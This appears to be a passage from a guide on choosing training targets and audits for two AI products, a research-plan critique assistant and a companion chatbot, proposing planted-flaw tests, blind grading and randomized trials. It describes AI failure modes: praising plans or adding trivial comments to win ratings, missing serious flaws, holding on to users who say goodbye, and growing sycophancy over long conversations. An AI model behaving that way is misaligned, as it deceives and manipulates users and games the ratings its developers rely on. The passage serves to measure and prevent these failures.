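An assistant that comments on research plans should help users reach a sounder plan the same day and, some months later, data that answer their research question. It can easily get more thumbs-ups by praising the plan and raise its comment count by adding trivial comments. The training signal should therefore come from experienced researchers who have the plan and enough time to check it when they compare replies. Users' ratings can help with tone, provided they can't outweigh a missed flaw.

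The assistant's most likely failure is not mentioning a serious problem. To measure how often this happens, the developer can take sound plans, add one known flaw to some of them, such as a sample made up of friends, and record how often the assistant points it out. The unaltered plans show how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a fifth of the plans have an added flaw, and the assistant flags 90% of these but also 60% of the sound ones. Of every 100 plans, it flags 18 correctly and 48 wrongly, so students would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

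Models will get better at finding the kinds of flaw the developer usually plants, so different researchers should choose the flaws for the audit. Experts should mark students' plans from before and after the conversation without knowing which is which. The team might decide in advance not to launch any version that misses more serious flaws than the current one, however popular it is. Months later, the team can ask a random group of students whether their data answered the question. If it assigned versions at random, as in the best productivity trials, it can compare the answers across versions.

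#### A companion chatbot

Users of a companion chatbot should have more say in the target, because one may want a friend to talk to and another only an entertaining story. If a user says she wants to feel less lonely, a reasonable target is that after a month she feels less lonely and sees other people at least as often as before. Minutes, messages and return visits can rise while she withdraws from her friends, so the developer should report these measures but not reward the chatbot for increasing them. The developer can train the chatbot on people's choices between replies, with a limit on replies that endorse harmful plans or false beliefs.

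Developers need to count some failures directly. One is holding on to users who are trying to leave, which developers can measure by how often the chatbot raises a new topic after a goodbye. The opposite failure is ending conversations that the user wants to continue, as the assistant Meta trained on heart reactions did. A third is agreeing with the user more and more over a long conversation, so graders have to read whole conversations and not just first replies.

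The audit could randomly assign users to the old or new version and ask them about loneliness and time spent with other people at the start and after a month. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations when 40% of participants drop out, the developer would need to invite about 2,600 people for each version. A random sample of that size would include only about 26 of the heaviest 1% of users, so the developer should recruit more of them outside the random sample and report their results separately. The developer should stop the launch if these heavy users become lonelier with the new version than with the old one, even if the average user is happier.
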